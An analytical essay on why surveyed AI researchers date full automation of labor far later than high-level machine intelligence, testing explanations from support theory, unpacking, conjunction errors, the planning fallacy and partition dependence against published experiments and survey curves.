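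*Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2005) describes experiments on forecasts of the future. Participants considered possible futures for Canada, including Quebec's secession, and for Japan. When they worked through more detailed scenarios, they raised their probabilities for many of them, and their totals for mutually exclusive and exhaustive futures exceeded 100%. This is the best evidence that the effect extends to open political questions for which specialists can't look up a base rate.

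The effect was strongest among the people Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and are wary of grand theories. Hedgehogs, by contrast, explain most things with one big idea. A hedgehog who is sure that Canada will hold together can read five routes to secession and find fault with each, while a fox is more likely to find some of them plausible and give each a little more weight. Similarly, in the historical studies, experts who were committed to a general theory and preferred settled explanations more often rejected the suggestion that history had nearly gone another way.

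*Expert Political judgment*, Collins's summary of Tetlock's book, reports that foxes also beat hedgehogs both at matching their probabilities to how often events happened and at telling likely events from unlikely ones. When events surprised them, foxes changed their probabilities by about 59% of the amount required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, while hedgehogs changed theirs by 19%. Selecting the AI researchers with the best forecasting records therefore might not remove an unpacking effect, and might even leave a group more prone to it.

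In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, an interview on effectivealtruism.org, Tetlock says his early work found that subject-matter experts occasionally gave incoherent probabilities, were overconfident, and were reluctant to change their minds.

### How large the effect is

The table lists the multipliers that can be calculated from the numbers. The first five rows compare a packed category with the sum of its separately judged parts. The last three are estimates from totals above 100%, assuming that packing removed the same fraction of support from every residual.

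| Who judged what | Source | Packed | Sum of parts | Odds multiplier (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, car faults, first pruned tree | Fischhoff and colleagues | 14% | 47% | 5.4 |
| Students, car faults, second pruned tree | Fischhoff and colleagues | 23% | 61% | 5.3 |
| Mechanics, car faults | Fischhoff and colleagues | 22% | 44% | 2.8 |
| House officers, diagnoses | Redelmeier and colleagues | 50% | 69% | 2.2 |
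| General participants, natural causes of death | Tversky and Koehler | 58% | 73% | 2.0 |
| Expert physicians, four outcomes | Redelmeier and colleagues | – | total 164% | about 2.4 |
| Basketball fans, eight teams | Fox | – | total 240% | about 3.0 |
| Basketball fans, four divisions | Fox | – | total 144% | about 1.7 |

For people who know the subject, the multipliers lie between about 1.7 and 3.0. That range is narrow for such different tasks, but several groups were small, and the estimate for expert physicians alone could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.9. The multiplier is also larger when the list has seven rivals than when it has three, so no single number describes the unpacking effect.

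The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Different researchers, using several methods, found that experts in several professions neglect unnamed possibilities, and the fault-tree result held up in later work. But nearly all of this evidence comes from experts judging parts separately, or from comparing a packed category with separately judged parts. There is much less evidence that a list inside one question changes experts' answers. It comes mainly from the CT-scan experiment, whose result was borderline, and the small effect of added detail in the fault trees is evidence against it. A multiplier of 2 or 3 is therefore better treated as a rough upper limit than as a forecast of how much listing occupations changes a single FAOL date.

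### From car faults to AI milestones

Mechanics, physicians and traders all learn how their cases turn out. A mechanic who blames the battery finds out within the hour whether that was the fault. AI researchers have seen machines take over many individual tasks, but no one has seen every occupation automated, so they can't use past cases to correct their impressions.

The time spans differ as well. Tetlock's original forecasting project mostly asked about outcomes one, three or five years ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examined predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about outcomes 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders, so expertise can still help over 25 years on some subjects. The average researcher's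 median date for FAOL in the 2024 survey was 74 years away, about three times as far ahead as the longest of these forecasts.

It's also unclear how relevant AI researchers' expertise is to the FAOL question. They know machine learning, but the survey asks them about surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople. They may be closer to the students who looked at the fault tree than to the mechanics in their knowledge of what makes those jobs hard, which would suggest a stronger effect than the physicians showed. But "all occupations" is a familiar category, and few respondents would need reminding that it includes surgeons. A list of jobs is more likely to draw attention to particular difficulties than to fill gaps in memory.

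The most important difference is in how the parts combine. Either a flat battery or a broken ignition is enough to stop a car from starting. A patient has one diagnosis or another, and one team or another wins the championship. In each case, the parts are alternative ways for the whole to be true. FAOL, however, covers every occupation, so each one listed is another condition that must be met.

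## What listing the parts does to the date of an "every task" milestone

If every listed occupation is another condition for full automation of labor (FAOL), it is also another way for FAOL to fail. Listing occupations should therefore make FAOL seem less likely, whereas listing faults makes a breakdown seem more likely. Support theory can explain the late FAOL dates only if listing occupations has this opposite effect.

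### The argument in six steps

1. FAOL is a universal milestone. It arrives by year t only if machines can do truck driving by then, and surgery, and every other occupation.
2. Denying an "and" statement produces an "or" statement. FAOL has not arrived by year t if truck driving still resists, or surgery does, or any other occupation does.
3. People who judge the probability of FAOL by year t weigh "machines can do every occupation" against "some occupation still resists". The alternative is packed, since it covers every occupation and names none.
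4. Naming occupations unpacks the alternative into something like "surgery, AI research or some other occupation still resists".
5. The unpacked alternative has at least as much support as the packed one, by the theory's main assumption.
6. If its support rises, the probability of FAOL falls. If this happens for every year, the whole curve drops and crosses 50% later.

Suppose that, for the year 2060, a researcher has a support of 30 for "every occupation" and 20 for "some occupation still resists". FAOL gets 60%. If thinking about surgeons and AI researchers raises the 20 to 40, FAOL gets 30/70, or 43%. The researcher's median date was before 2060 and is now after it. (The figures are invented.)

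The first two steps are logic, and the last two apply *Support Theory*'s prediction that unpacking the alternative lowers the judged probability of the focal hypothesis. The psychology in between is less certain, because a list of jobs could also change the support for "every occupation". Someone who thinks about surgery, for example, may picture a robot operating successfully. Support theory has a rule for lists joined by "or" but none for lists joined by "and", so the argument relies on support for "every occupation" staying about the same. If the list raised support for both sides by the same proportion, the date would not move.

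The parts also overlap, unlike main causes of death, because surgery and AI research can both resist automation in 2060. Someone can consistently give each a 50% chance of resisting and give "at least one of them resists" only 60%. So for FAOL, probabilities for the parts that add up to more than the probability of the whole are not a sign of a mistake, and multipliers from experiments that add up separate judgments don't carry over directly. The theory's main assumption is about parts that don't overlap, so a strict version of the list would be "surgery resists, or surgery doesn't but some other occupation does", though few people are likely to think in those terms.

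### Milestones that need only one success

The prediction reverses when a single success is enough, as in the survey's task about unsolved problems in mathematics, where AI has to solve only one problem on a list. The question mentions the Millennium Prize problems as a group but doesn't name any. Naming the Riemann hypothesis and the others would unpack the focal hypothesis, so the forecast date should move earlier.

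Another task requires AI to beat professional game testers at all Atari games. The description that Grace and colleagues used mentions *Frostbite*, a game that was difficult for early AI systems. Mentioning it draws attention to a way AI could fail, so it should make the forecast date later. No respondent saw a version without *Frostbite*, so we can't tell from the survey whether it did.

A pair of questions about the same jobs would be a better test. Researchers could ask one group when machines will be able to do at least one job in a set, and another group when machines will be able to do all of them, with and without naming the jobs. If naming difficult jobs just makes people more pessimistic about AI progress, both dates should move later. Support theory predicts that the "all" date will move later and the "at least one" date earlier. AI Impacts has not asked such a pair.

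The direction also depends on what the list contains. Naming developments that could bring about full automation, such as cheap general-purpose robots or AI systems that design better ones, would unpack the focal side even for a universal milestone. Support theory therefore implies that more detail makes the forecast date for FAOL later only when the detail is about obstacles.

### From odds to years

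Support theory makes predictions about odds, but the puzzle in the survey is about years. Converting one into the other requires a curve. A convenient choice is to let the odds that a milestone has arrived within t years be

odds(t) = (t / m)^b

Here m is the median wait, since the odds are even when t equals m, and b determines how quickly the odds rise. Doubling t doubles the odds when b is 1 and quadruples them when b is 2.

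In 2023, respondents' average curve for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reached 10% after 4 years and 50% after 24. A probability of 10% means odds of 1/9, so

(4 / 24)^b = 1/9, which gives b = ln 9 / ln 6 ≈ 1.23

This simple curve is close to the average of gamma curves that AI Impacts used. It gives HLMI an 83% chance by 2110, compared with 80% for the average curve in Adamczewski's rerun.

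Now suppose that listing obstacles multiplies the support for the alternative by k and leaves the focal support alone. The odds of arrival are divided by k in every year:

odds(t) = (t / m)^b / k

They are even when (t / m)^b = k, so the new median wait is

m × k^(1/b)

All the other waits on the curve grow by the same factor, k^(1/b).

In 2023, the FAOL median was 93 years away, 3.9 times as far as the HLMI median of 24 years. Solving 24 × k^(1/1.23) = 93 gives k ≈ 5.3. To produce this gap, "some occupation still resists" would need about five times the support of "some task still resists", relative to the support for success.

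The same k moves the 10% point from 4 years to 15.5 years, and respondents' average forecast for a 10% chance of FAOL was 14 years. The results are similar for the other two rounds for which Grace and colleagues give 10% dates.

| Survey | HLMI wait, 10% / 50% | b | FAOL wait, 50% | k required | FAOL wait for 10%, predicted / reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9 / 45 years | 1.37 | 120 years | 3.8 | 24 / 20 years |
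| 2022 | 7 / 38 years | 1.30 | 142 years | 5.5 | 26 / 28 years |
| 2023 | 4 / 24 years | 1.23 | 93 years | 5.3 | 15.5 / 14 years |

The values of b and k and the predicted waits are calculated from the published average curves, and AI Impacts did not report them. They show how strong an unpacking effect would have to be to produce the whole gap, but not that such an effect occurred.

The match at 10% is weak evidence for support theory, since anything that made all the waits about four times as long would produce it. If respondents thought jobs were much harder to automate than tasks, their curve could look the same. Rounding also makes the prediction for 2023 imprecise, because a reported wait of 4 years could be anything from 3.5 to 4.5, which puts the prediction anywhere between 14 and 17 years.

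The value of k can also be estimated without fitting a curve. Adamczewski's averages for 2110 give HLMI an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, and FAOL an even chance. The odds differ by a factor of 4, so a required multiplier of 4 or 5 doesn't depend much on the choice of curve.

### The multiplier the gap would require

The experiments gave multipliers of about 1.7 to 3.0 among people who knew their subject. On the 2023 average curve, a multiplier of 2 would move the median from 2047 to 2065, and a multiplier of 3 would move it to 2082. Respondents' FAOL date was 2116, so even with a multiplier of 3, something else would have to lower the odds by a further factor of 1.8 to reach that date.

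Students who judged car faults showed multipliers above 5, so an effect of the required size has a precedent. But those multipliers came from adding up separate judgments, and each FAOL forecast is a single judgment.

The average curves also understate the required multiplier, k. Suppose one researcher is nearly certain that HLMI will arrive in about 10 years and another is nearly certain that it will take about 60. Each has a steep curve, but their average rises slowly. Even a large change in the odds moves the date only a little on a steep curve, so individual forecasts would need a larger k to produce the gap.

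The median fixed-probabilities answers for HLMI are 5, 20 and 50 years. For someone who gave all three answers, b would be about 1.6 between the first two points and 2.4 between the last two. To make that person's waits 3.9 times as long, k would have to be about 9 with the lower b and about 26 with the higher one. With the lower b, a k of 2 would move a 2047 median only to about 2060, and a k of 3 only to about 2071.

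The fixed-years answers support the same conclusion without requiring a curve. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years and FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years, which are odds of 1 and 1/9. The HLMI odds would be higher by year 50, so k would have to be more than 9.

These individual figures are rough because they compare the medians of two different groups. FAOL answers for the end of the century also fall into two opposing clusters, so the median can shift a long way if a few people move from one cluster to the other. Still, the results in both formats suggest that the effect on a typical respondent would have to be several times larger than the effects measured in experts to explain the gap. An unpacking effect of ordinary size could account for at most a few decades of it.

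### Single jobs that come after "every task"

Unpacking explains the survey's other inconsistency even less completely. In the 2023 results, surgeon and AI researcher both reached their 50% points after HLMI. In the averages, "machines still can't do surgery" is therefore more probable than "machines still can't do some task", although the first statement implies the second.

Psychologists call this kind of mistake a conjunction fallacy. The best-known example is from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't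 be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judged by resemblance, and Linda sounds more like a feminist than like a bank teller.

The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, so the researchers tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Of 75 students, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. Internists made the same mistake in their own field. When they ranked the symptoms a patient was likely to have, an average of 91% ranked a pair of symptoms above the less likely member of the pair. For a patient with a blood clot in the lung, the pair was shortness of breath and partial paralysis, and the less likely symptom was partial paralysis.

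Another of their experiments is a closer parallel to the AI survey. One group estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" would appear in four pages of a novel, and another estimated how many would have "n" as their sixth letter. Every word of the first kind is also of the second kind, yet the median estimate was 13.4 for the first and 4.7 for the second. People can easily think of words ending in "-ing", but "n in sixth place" is a poor prompt for memory. "Some task still can't be automated" may be a poor prompt too, whereas AI researchers know what makes their own job hard. This would explain why one job seems a bigger obstacle than all tasks together, but nobody has tested it on AI forecasts.

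Tversky and Kahneman use the word "fallacy" only when people compare both statements directly. When the conflict appears only between separate groups, as it does in the AI survey, they call it a conjunction error. In their main experiment, participants ranked eight statements about Linda, and the two critical statements got much the same ranks whether one group saw both or separate groups saw one each. Even among doctoral students with advanced training in decision theory, 85% broke the conjunction rule when both statements were in the list.

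In a simpler version, social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated just the two critical statements, and only 36% broke the rule. AI researchers have similar training. Most of them might well correct conflicting forecasts for HLMI and a single job if they saw the two side by side, but fewer might notice the conflict in a long questionnaire.

Support theory permits this kind of error without predicting it. Let A be "some task still resists in 2050", B be "surgery still resists", and C be "surgery doesn't, but some other task does". The main assumption requires only that

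s(A) ≤ s(B) + s(C)

This puts an upper limit on the support for A but no lower limit. If B has a support of 30 and C has 20, A could have 45 or 15. If the support for success is the same in both questions, surgery gets a later date than HLMI only if A has less than 30, which is less support than B, one of its parts.

Ordinary unpacking results are much milder. In the causes-of-death experiment, the 58% for natural causes was still well above the 33% for the largest part. Late dates for surgeons and AI researchers therefore aren't evidence for support theory, which would have fit earlier dates equally well. Another idea, such as resemblance or ease of recall, is needed to explain why one job outweighs the general phrase.

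### Whether earlier questions work like a list

The FAOL definition refers only to "all occupations" and "any occupation", but the argument about FAOL treats the five earlier questions about occupations as if they were part of the FAOL question. In the formal theory, support belongs to a description, and the FAOL description is the same whether or not someone has just given dates for five jobs. Any effect of the earlier questions therefore has to come from memory and salience, the psychological reasons that unpacking has an effect, which could plausibly carry over from one question to the next.

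Grace and colleagues mention this possibility in their preprint, where they say the gap could conceivably come from "the act of thinking through specific examples shifting overall anticipations". They don't test it, and the published results can't settle it, because all 774 people in the FAOL group answered the occupation questions first.

The Linda experiments provide some evidence that mentioning a possibility within a question can affect the answer. Separate groups rated, from 1 to 9, how likely it was that Linda is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The two descriptions cover the same cases, but the average rating was 3.3 for the first and 3.9 for the second, a statistically significant difference. Mentioning feminism made it seem more likely that Linda is a bank teller, as support theory predicts. However, the effect was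 modest, and the mention was in the description people rated, not in an earlier question.

In the fixed-probabilities format, with extreme answers trimmed, the 50% date for FAOL moved about 38 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The date for the job that respondents expected to be among the last automated moved about 32 years earlier, while the date for truck drivers hardly changed. This pattern is consistent with people basing their FAOL date on the hard job they had just considered. But distant dates tend to move by more years than near ones whatever the cause, and both estimates have confidence intervals about 50 years wide.

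Other results are evidence against a carry-over. In Koehler and colleagues' college-majors experiment, naming all four majors in the instructions did not unpack the residual.

In 2023, the AI survey included an experiment on the effect of adding an example. Respondents read a definition of AI safety research and some examples of it, then said how much society should prioritize it. Half saw four examples, and the other half saw the same four plus a fifth, about bias in AI models. With 1,329 respondents, the difference between the groups was close to zero (p = 0.56). This is only weak evidence that AI researchers don't react strongly to every addition to a list, because the question was about priorities rather than probabilities, and a fifth example may add little to four.

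Each person in the FAOL group gave three answers for each of five jobs, including one job they had to think of themselves. If effort makes possibilities more salient, this should have a stronger effect than reading examples named in the instructions.

The hypothesis also requires the HLMI group to have had fewer obstacles in mind. Most of them estimated dates for four specific tasks, possibly before the HLMI question, but few of those tasks looked like lasting obstacles. Respondents expected all but six of the 39 tasks to be feasible within ten years. If every set of four was equally likely, about half of these respondents got none of the six slow tasks (calculated). By contrast, the FAOL group's last example was always a job that the respondent expected to be automated later than most.

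AI Impacts could test the carry-over by giving a random half of the FAOL group the final question first. If the earlier questions work like a list, that half should give earlier dates. If both halves give the same dates, the late FAOL forecasts must come from something else, such as the word "occupation".

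## Listing the steps of a job lengthens time estimates

In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents give years rather than probabilities. This may feel more like estimating how long a job will take than weighing two possibilities. Listing the parts of a task can also change time estimates, so the list of occupations might lead respondents to give later FAOL dates for reasons unrelated to support theory.

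### The planning fallacy

People tend to expect to finish a task sooner than they actually do, and sooner than they remember finishing similar tasks. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky attributed it to the "inside view", in which people imagine how this particular task will unfold and neglect how long such tasks usually take. Another explanation is that people consult the past but misremember how long similar tasks took.

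Justin Kruger and Matt Evans (2004) suspected that people also leave out some of the work. They asked participants how many days their Christmas shopping would take. Some answered straight away, and others first listed everyone they planned to buy for. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* (Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, 2014) reports that those who made the list gave longer estimates. Kruger and Evans took the idea from support theory, but their explanation relies only on addition. Someone who thinks of six presents at two hours each expects to spend 12 hours. If making the list reminds them of two more people, the estimate rises to 16 hours.

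### Timing the parts before the whole

Forsyth and Burt (2008) compared single estimates for several jobs together with the sum of separate estimates for each job. In one experiment, two groups predicted how long six small office jobs, such as delivering letters and proofreading, would take. Each group gave one figure for three of the jobs together and separate figures for the other three, with the two sets swapped between groups. The single figures were 2% and 5% too high, while the sums of the separate figures were 9% and 10% too high. In another experiment, the single figures were 13% and 26% too low, and the sums were 0% and 8% too low. Adding up separate estimates gave a longer total in both experiments, but a more accurate one only in the second, where the single figures were too low.

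FAOL respondents do something slightly different, because they date five occupations and then make a fresh judgment about all of them. *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation* (Roy, Burns and Radzevick, 2019) tested the same order of questions, though with estimates of past durations. In the experiment, 54 students watched three short science videos lasting just under nine minutes in total. On average, students who estimated the total first underestimated it by about 4%, while those who estimated each video first overestimated the total by about 16%. Estimating the parts first therefore lengthened the overall estimate by about a fifth (calculated from the published averages).

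The students had just watched all three videos, so they are unlikely to have forgotten one. Roy and colleagues favor anchoring as the explanation, in which the first number a person gives pulls later ones towards it or biases them in the same direction. People tend to overestimate short durations, and a student who starts with a single video may carry that error over to the total. In a follow-up with 59 students, the researchers told half of them how long the first video really was. The totals from that half were about 6% too short, against 22% too long for students who had to estimate the first video themselves. Giving dates for five occupations could influence a FAOL date in the same way, without reminding anyone of a job they had overlooked.

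### Which steps lengthen an estimate

Naming the steps of a job can also shorten an estimate, which couldn't happen if listing worked only by reminding people of forgotten work. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 students at the University of Trento how long it would take to format a dictionary entry to match a printed copy. The average answer was 8.5 minutes when the question named no steps, 6.2 minutes when it mentioned the easy steps of adding italics and boldface, and 12.7 minutes when it mentioned the hard step of inserting special phonetic characters. After an adjustment for computer skills, the averages were 9.7, 6.3 and 11.5 minutes. The drop for the easy steps was statistically significant, but the researchers don't report a significant rise for the hard one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that naming easy steps shortens an estimate than that naming hard steps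 lengthens it.

The position of a step also seems to matter. Another 101 students imagined they had just been jogging and had to get ready for a date. They expected to need 58 minutes on average, compared with 74 when the question mentioned taking off their jogging clothes and 49 when it mentioned putting on the clothes they had chosen. Only the difference between 74 and 49 was significant.

Undressing can't account for the longer estimates, since students who mentioned it allowed only about four minutes for it. The estimates differed mostly in how much time people gave each activity. Those who read about putting on their chosen clothes listed at least as many activities as those who read about no steps, but allowed about 9 minutes for each instead of 13. Hadjichristidis and colleagues think people imagine what comes after a named step more fully than what comes before it. In another experiment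 with 67 people, those who read about the early step did report picturing the task in more detail.

The same researchers conclude that listing typical steps, which people would think of anyway, makes no difference, but their evidence is weak. The average estimate was 65 minutes when they mentioned taking a shower, compared with 49 when they mentioned nothing. This increase of about a third was proportionally slightly larger than the one for taking off jogging clothes. It wasn't statistically significant, but with 125 students and widely scattered answers, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

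This scheme doesn't clearly predict how the job that FAOL respondents come up with themselves affects their estimates. They choose it because they expect it to be slow to automate, which should lengthen their estimates. But it also comes last in the sequence, and late steps shortened estimates in the experiment with the date. Nobody has tested the effect of a step that is both slow and late.

### Software teams estimating other people's projects

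Professional estimators may not need a list of steps. Jørgensen (2004), in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, hired seven teams from a large consultancy, each with an experienced project manager and one or two developers. Each team estimated one project as a whole and another by adding up estimates for its activities. The company had finished or nearly finished both projects, but nobody on the teams knew anything about them.

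| Project | Actual work-hours | Average estimate as a whole | Average estimate from the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,340 | 1,413 | 1,406 |
| B | 766 | 1,191 | 999 |

(For project B as a whole, Jørgensen's text gives 1,091 hours, but the four estimates he lists average 1,191.)

Adding up the activities did not lengthen the estimates, but it did make them more accurate. The summed estimates were off by an average of 23% for project A and 31% for project B, compared with 45% and 55% for estimates of the whole. Each average comes from only three or four teams, and Jørgensen ran no significance tests, so the results can't rule out a moderate effect. Still, this experiment is in one respect the closest of the experiments to AI forecasting, because the teams were specialists estimating work that other people would do.

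Earlier software studies had mixed results. Jørgensen cites one by Moløkken in which professionals who estimated a project part by part were more overoptimistic than those who estimated it as a whole. For *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* (1997), Connolly and Dean had advanced programming students estimate how long their own projects would take. Estimating part by part improved accuracy in one experiment but not in the other, and it didn't reduce the students' overconfidence. Almost half of the actual times fell in the outermost 1% tails of the ranges they had predicted.

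### Adding time and weighing possibilities

In support theory, a researcher who has just been reminded of surgery weighs success against failure by a given year, and surgery affects the forecast to the extent that it makes failure more convincing. A researcher who adds up time assumes that full automation will happen and includes the extra years that surgery will take. They would add five years even if they had no doubt that surgical robots would arrive five years after everything else.

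The two mechanisms can also move a forecast date in opposite directions. Support theory predicts that researchers will give an earlier date when a question mentions cheap general-purpose robots. But a researcher who is adding up the time each step takes may count building the robots as another step and give a later date.

AI Impacts could test this by mentioning such robots to a random half of respondents. If that half gave later dates, it would count against support theory. Earlier dates would be harder to interpret, because planning can also make people optimistic. Peetz, Buehler and Wilson (2010), cited by Hadjichristidis and colleagues, found that thinking about a task concretely lengthens estimates when people focus on obstacles but shortens them when they focus on plans.

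### Chores come one after another, but AI capabilities don't

Suppose a respondent has to say in how many years FAOL will have a 50% chance. They think of office work and allow 20 years. Then they remember surgeons and add 15 years, and AI researchers and add another 20, which makes 55. This would be reasonable if engineers had to finish automating offices before they could start on surgery. A person getting ready for a date does have to shower before dressing. But companies and laboratories work on many capabilities at once, and if work on all three starts today, they are finished in 20 years. With d₁, d₂, … dₙ for the time each occupation takes, the two calculations are

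one after another: d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

side by side: the largest of d₁, d₂, … dₙ

The software results don't show which calculation people use for dates, because hours of work add up even when people work side by side, but calendar years don't.

Uncertainty makes the side-by-side date later than this simple rule implies. Suppose three independent capabilities each have a 50% chance of arriving within 10 years, and the same chance of arriving in each year until they do. The chance that all three arrive within 10 years is only 12.5%, and the median wait for the last of them is about 23 years. If work on each could start only after the previous one was complete, the median wait would be about 39 years. Adding the three 50% dates gives 30 years, which is too long for work done side by side and too short for work done in sequence. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen warn in *When 2 + 2 should be 5* that only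 predicted averages can safely be added in this way. In practice, AI capabilities share chips, methods and money, so they are likely to arrive closer together than independent ones would.

When progress on all occupations happens in parallel, a list can still change the FAOL date, but only if it includes an occupation slower to automate than any the respondent had considered. The FAOL date should then be no earlier than the date for that occupation. The survey's request for a job that will be among the last to become automatable could have this effect, and the later date would be a correction rather than an error.

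The laboratory tasks also differ from AI forecasting in other ways. Most were familiar tasks that took minutes or days, and the people estimating them usually imagined doing the work themselves. AI researchers would not be automating surgery themselves, and nobody has a reliable list of the steps. These differences may weaken the effect. Carney (2023) reported on a conference poster that unpacking lengthens time estimates only under aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance rather than a lack of knowledge. Much of the uncertainty about automating surgery comes from not knowing how hard the problem is. However, a poster is slight evidence, and the finding needs a full study.

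The effects are also small next to the gap in the AI survey. The largest increase in these experiments was the 50% rise for special characters, before the adjustment for computer skills. If respondents in 2023 would have given FAOL the same 24-year wait as HLMI when not shown a list, a 50% increase would make the wait 36 years. That would put FAOL in 2059, whereas the survey's date was 2116.

### Answers in years and answers in probabilities

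If people add up time, listing occupations should have its strongest effect in the fixed-probabilities format, where they can add the extra years directly to their answers. If they weigh possibilities as support theory describes, the effect should be strongest in the fixed-years format, where they judge how likely FAOL is by a given date.

Neither format fully rules out the way of thinking that the other encourages. Someone asked for the probability of FAOL within 50 years may sketch a timeline, find that it ends in year 55, and answer 30%. Someone asked for the year by which FAOL is 50% likely may consider 2060, weigh the odds, and choose a later year.

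A proper test needs four groups, so that in each format some respondents answer questions about occupations before the FAOL question and others don't. Researchers could then compare how much the list of occupations lengthens the median wait within each format. They couldn't compare the formats directly, because the format itself changes the dates. In the existing results, FAOL comes much later than HLMI in both formats, so adding time could explain the whole gap only if people also work out a timeline when they answer in probabilities.

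If respondents date FAOL later than HLMI because they are adding a stage of fixed length, the 10% and 50% dates should both be later by the same number of years. But in the 2023 average curves that Grace and colleagues published, FAOL trails HLMI by 10 years at the 10% point and 69 years at the 50% point. So if respondents are adding stages, they must be very unsure how long the stages will last. That is plausible for AI, but it would produce a stretched curve much like the one support theory predicts.

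Having respondents think aloud might separate the two mechanisms more easily. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest this method for duration estimates, and AI Impacts' trial respondents used it when answering its questions. A researcher who is adding up time should talk about what has to happen next, while one who is weighing possibilities should talk about whether AI will still be unable to do some job.

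## How the answer options themselves pull probabilities

A probability can shift with the number of options a question offers, as well as with how respondents think about what AI will be able to do. Psychologists use the term partition dependence for the tendency of judged probabilities to drift towards an equal split across the categories a question lists or suggests. The drift should be strongest where people have little evidence, as when they forecast the automation of every occupation.

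### The equal split and how people adjust it

Someone who knows nothing about ten contestants might give each a 10% chance. This equal split, 1/n for each of n categories, is called the ignorance prior. It depends on how people divide up the possibilities, which can change with the wording of the question. *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, 2003) gives an example. When asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, people tend to think of two outcomes, yes and no, which suggests a probability of 1/2. When asked how likely Sunday is to be the hottest day of the week, they tend to think of seven days, which suggests 1/7.

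Fox and Levav (2004), in *Partition-Edit-Count*, suggest that people might judge a probability by ruling out some possibilities, counting those that remain, and reporting the share of them that fit the question.

Most people know something about the subject, so they adjust the equal split, but usually not by enough. A simple formula for this is

P = λ × (m / n) + (1 − λ) × q

Here n is the number of categories, m is the number of categories that make up the event, and q is the probability based on the person's evidence alone. The weight λ ranges from 0, where the categories have no influence, to 1, where they fully determine the answer.

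Suppose a voter's evidence gives left-wing parties a 30% chance of winning the most seats, and λ is 0.25. If the options are "a left-wing party" and "any other party", the voter answers 0.25 × 1/2 + 0.75 × 30%, or 35%. If the question lists two left-wing parties separately, they make up two of the three options, and their total rises to 39% even though the voter has learned nothing new about either party.

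### What the wording experiments found

Fox and Rottenstreich asked 94 people about three events they knew little about, concerning the weather, a women's lacrosse league and a stock price. Among people who read wording that suggested many outcomes (n), 49% gave a probability of 1/n, compared with 19% of those who read wording that suggested two.

To check whether the many-outcome wording simply makes any event sound less likely, the researchers asked another 42 people how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would fall on a weekday. For this question, splitting the week into seven days gives 5/7, or 71%, while splitting it into two outcomes gives 50%. The average answer was 72% with the many-outcome wording and 61% with the two-outcome wording.

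The effect also appeared when people had some evidence. In another experiment, 73 people estimated the chance that a job applicant would get an offer, after learning that 10 of 100 applicants would get one and reading part of a recommendation letter. The median estimate was 40% with the two-outcome wording and 23% with the other wording.

In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated these experiments online with 603 American adults. Each weight in the table is the difference between the average answers divided by the difference between the equal splits.

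| Event | Equal split, two-outcome / many-outcome wording | Average answer, two-outcome / many-outcome wording | Implied λ (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% / 14% | 32% / 27% | 0.15 |
| Michigan wins the lacrosse title | 50% / 14% | 28% / 25% | 0.08 |
| IBM is the best of 30 stocks | 50% / 3% | 20% / 18% | 0.04 |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 50% / 71% | 57% / 67% | 0.47 |
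| The applicant gets an offer | 50% / 10% | 60% / 48% | 0.31 |

These weights are probably too low, because the wording didn't change how everyone divided up the possibilities. Even with the two-outcome wording, about a third of participants put Sunday's chance within five points of 1/7. The IBM difference wasn't statistically significant, and the lacrosse result depended on the test. Ding and Feldman also failed to reproduce an experiment in which the wording changed how many people took a bet. In the original, 23% took it under one wording and 11% under the other, but in their replication the figures were 21% and 24%. They call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a replication database, lists the outcome as "mixed". The effect seems to be real, but smaller and less reliable than the 2003 results suggested.

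In five studies reported in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) found that the answer options had less influence on the probabilities given by people who knew more about the subject. Leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes helping others state probabilities, still showed the bias.

In a more direct study of learning, See, Fox and Rottenstreich (2006) showed people series of objects such as colored shapes. The probabilities people gave afterwards fell between the frequencies they had seen and an equal split over each feature's possible values. People who felt more confident about what they had learned were generally pulled less toward the equal split. AI researchers forecasting full automation of labor (FAOL) have no such series to learn from.

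*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports the same dependence on the answer options when people state a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number.

### Prices in betting markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, found signs of partition dependence in four sets of data. Such a bias should be hard to sustain in a market, because traders who spot a biased price can profit by correcting it.

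In their laboratory markets, 192 people traded on financial, sports and weather outcomes. The researchers divided each range of outcomes into four intervals and merged two of them, so each group traded three contracts. One group had separate contracts for the two highest intervals, and another had a single contract covering both. A summary in The Journalist's Resource with the same title gives the prices for a temperature in Münster. Traders with separate contracts priced 20 to 23.9 degrees Celsius at 35% and anything higher at 50%, a total of 85%, while those with the single contract priced it at 71%.

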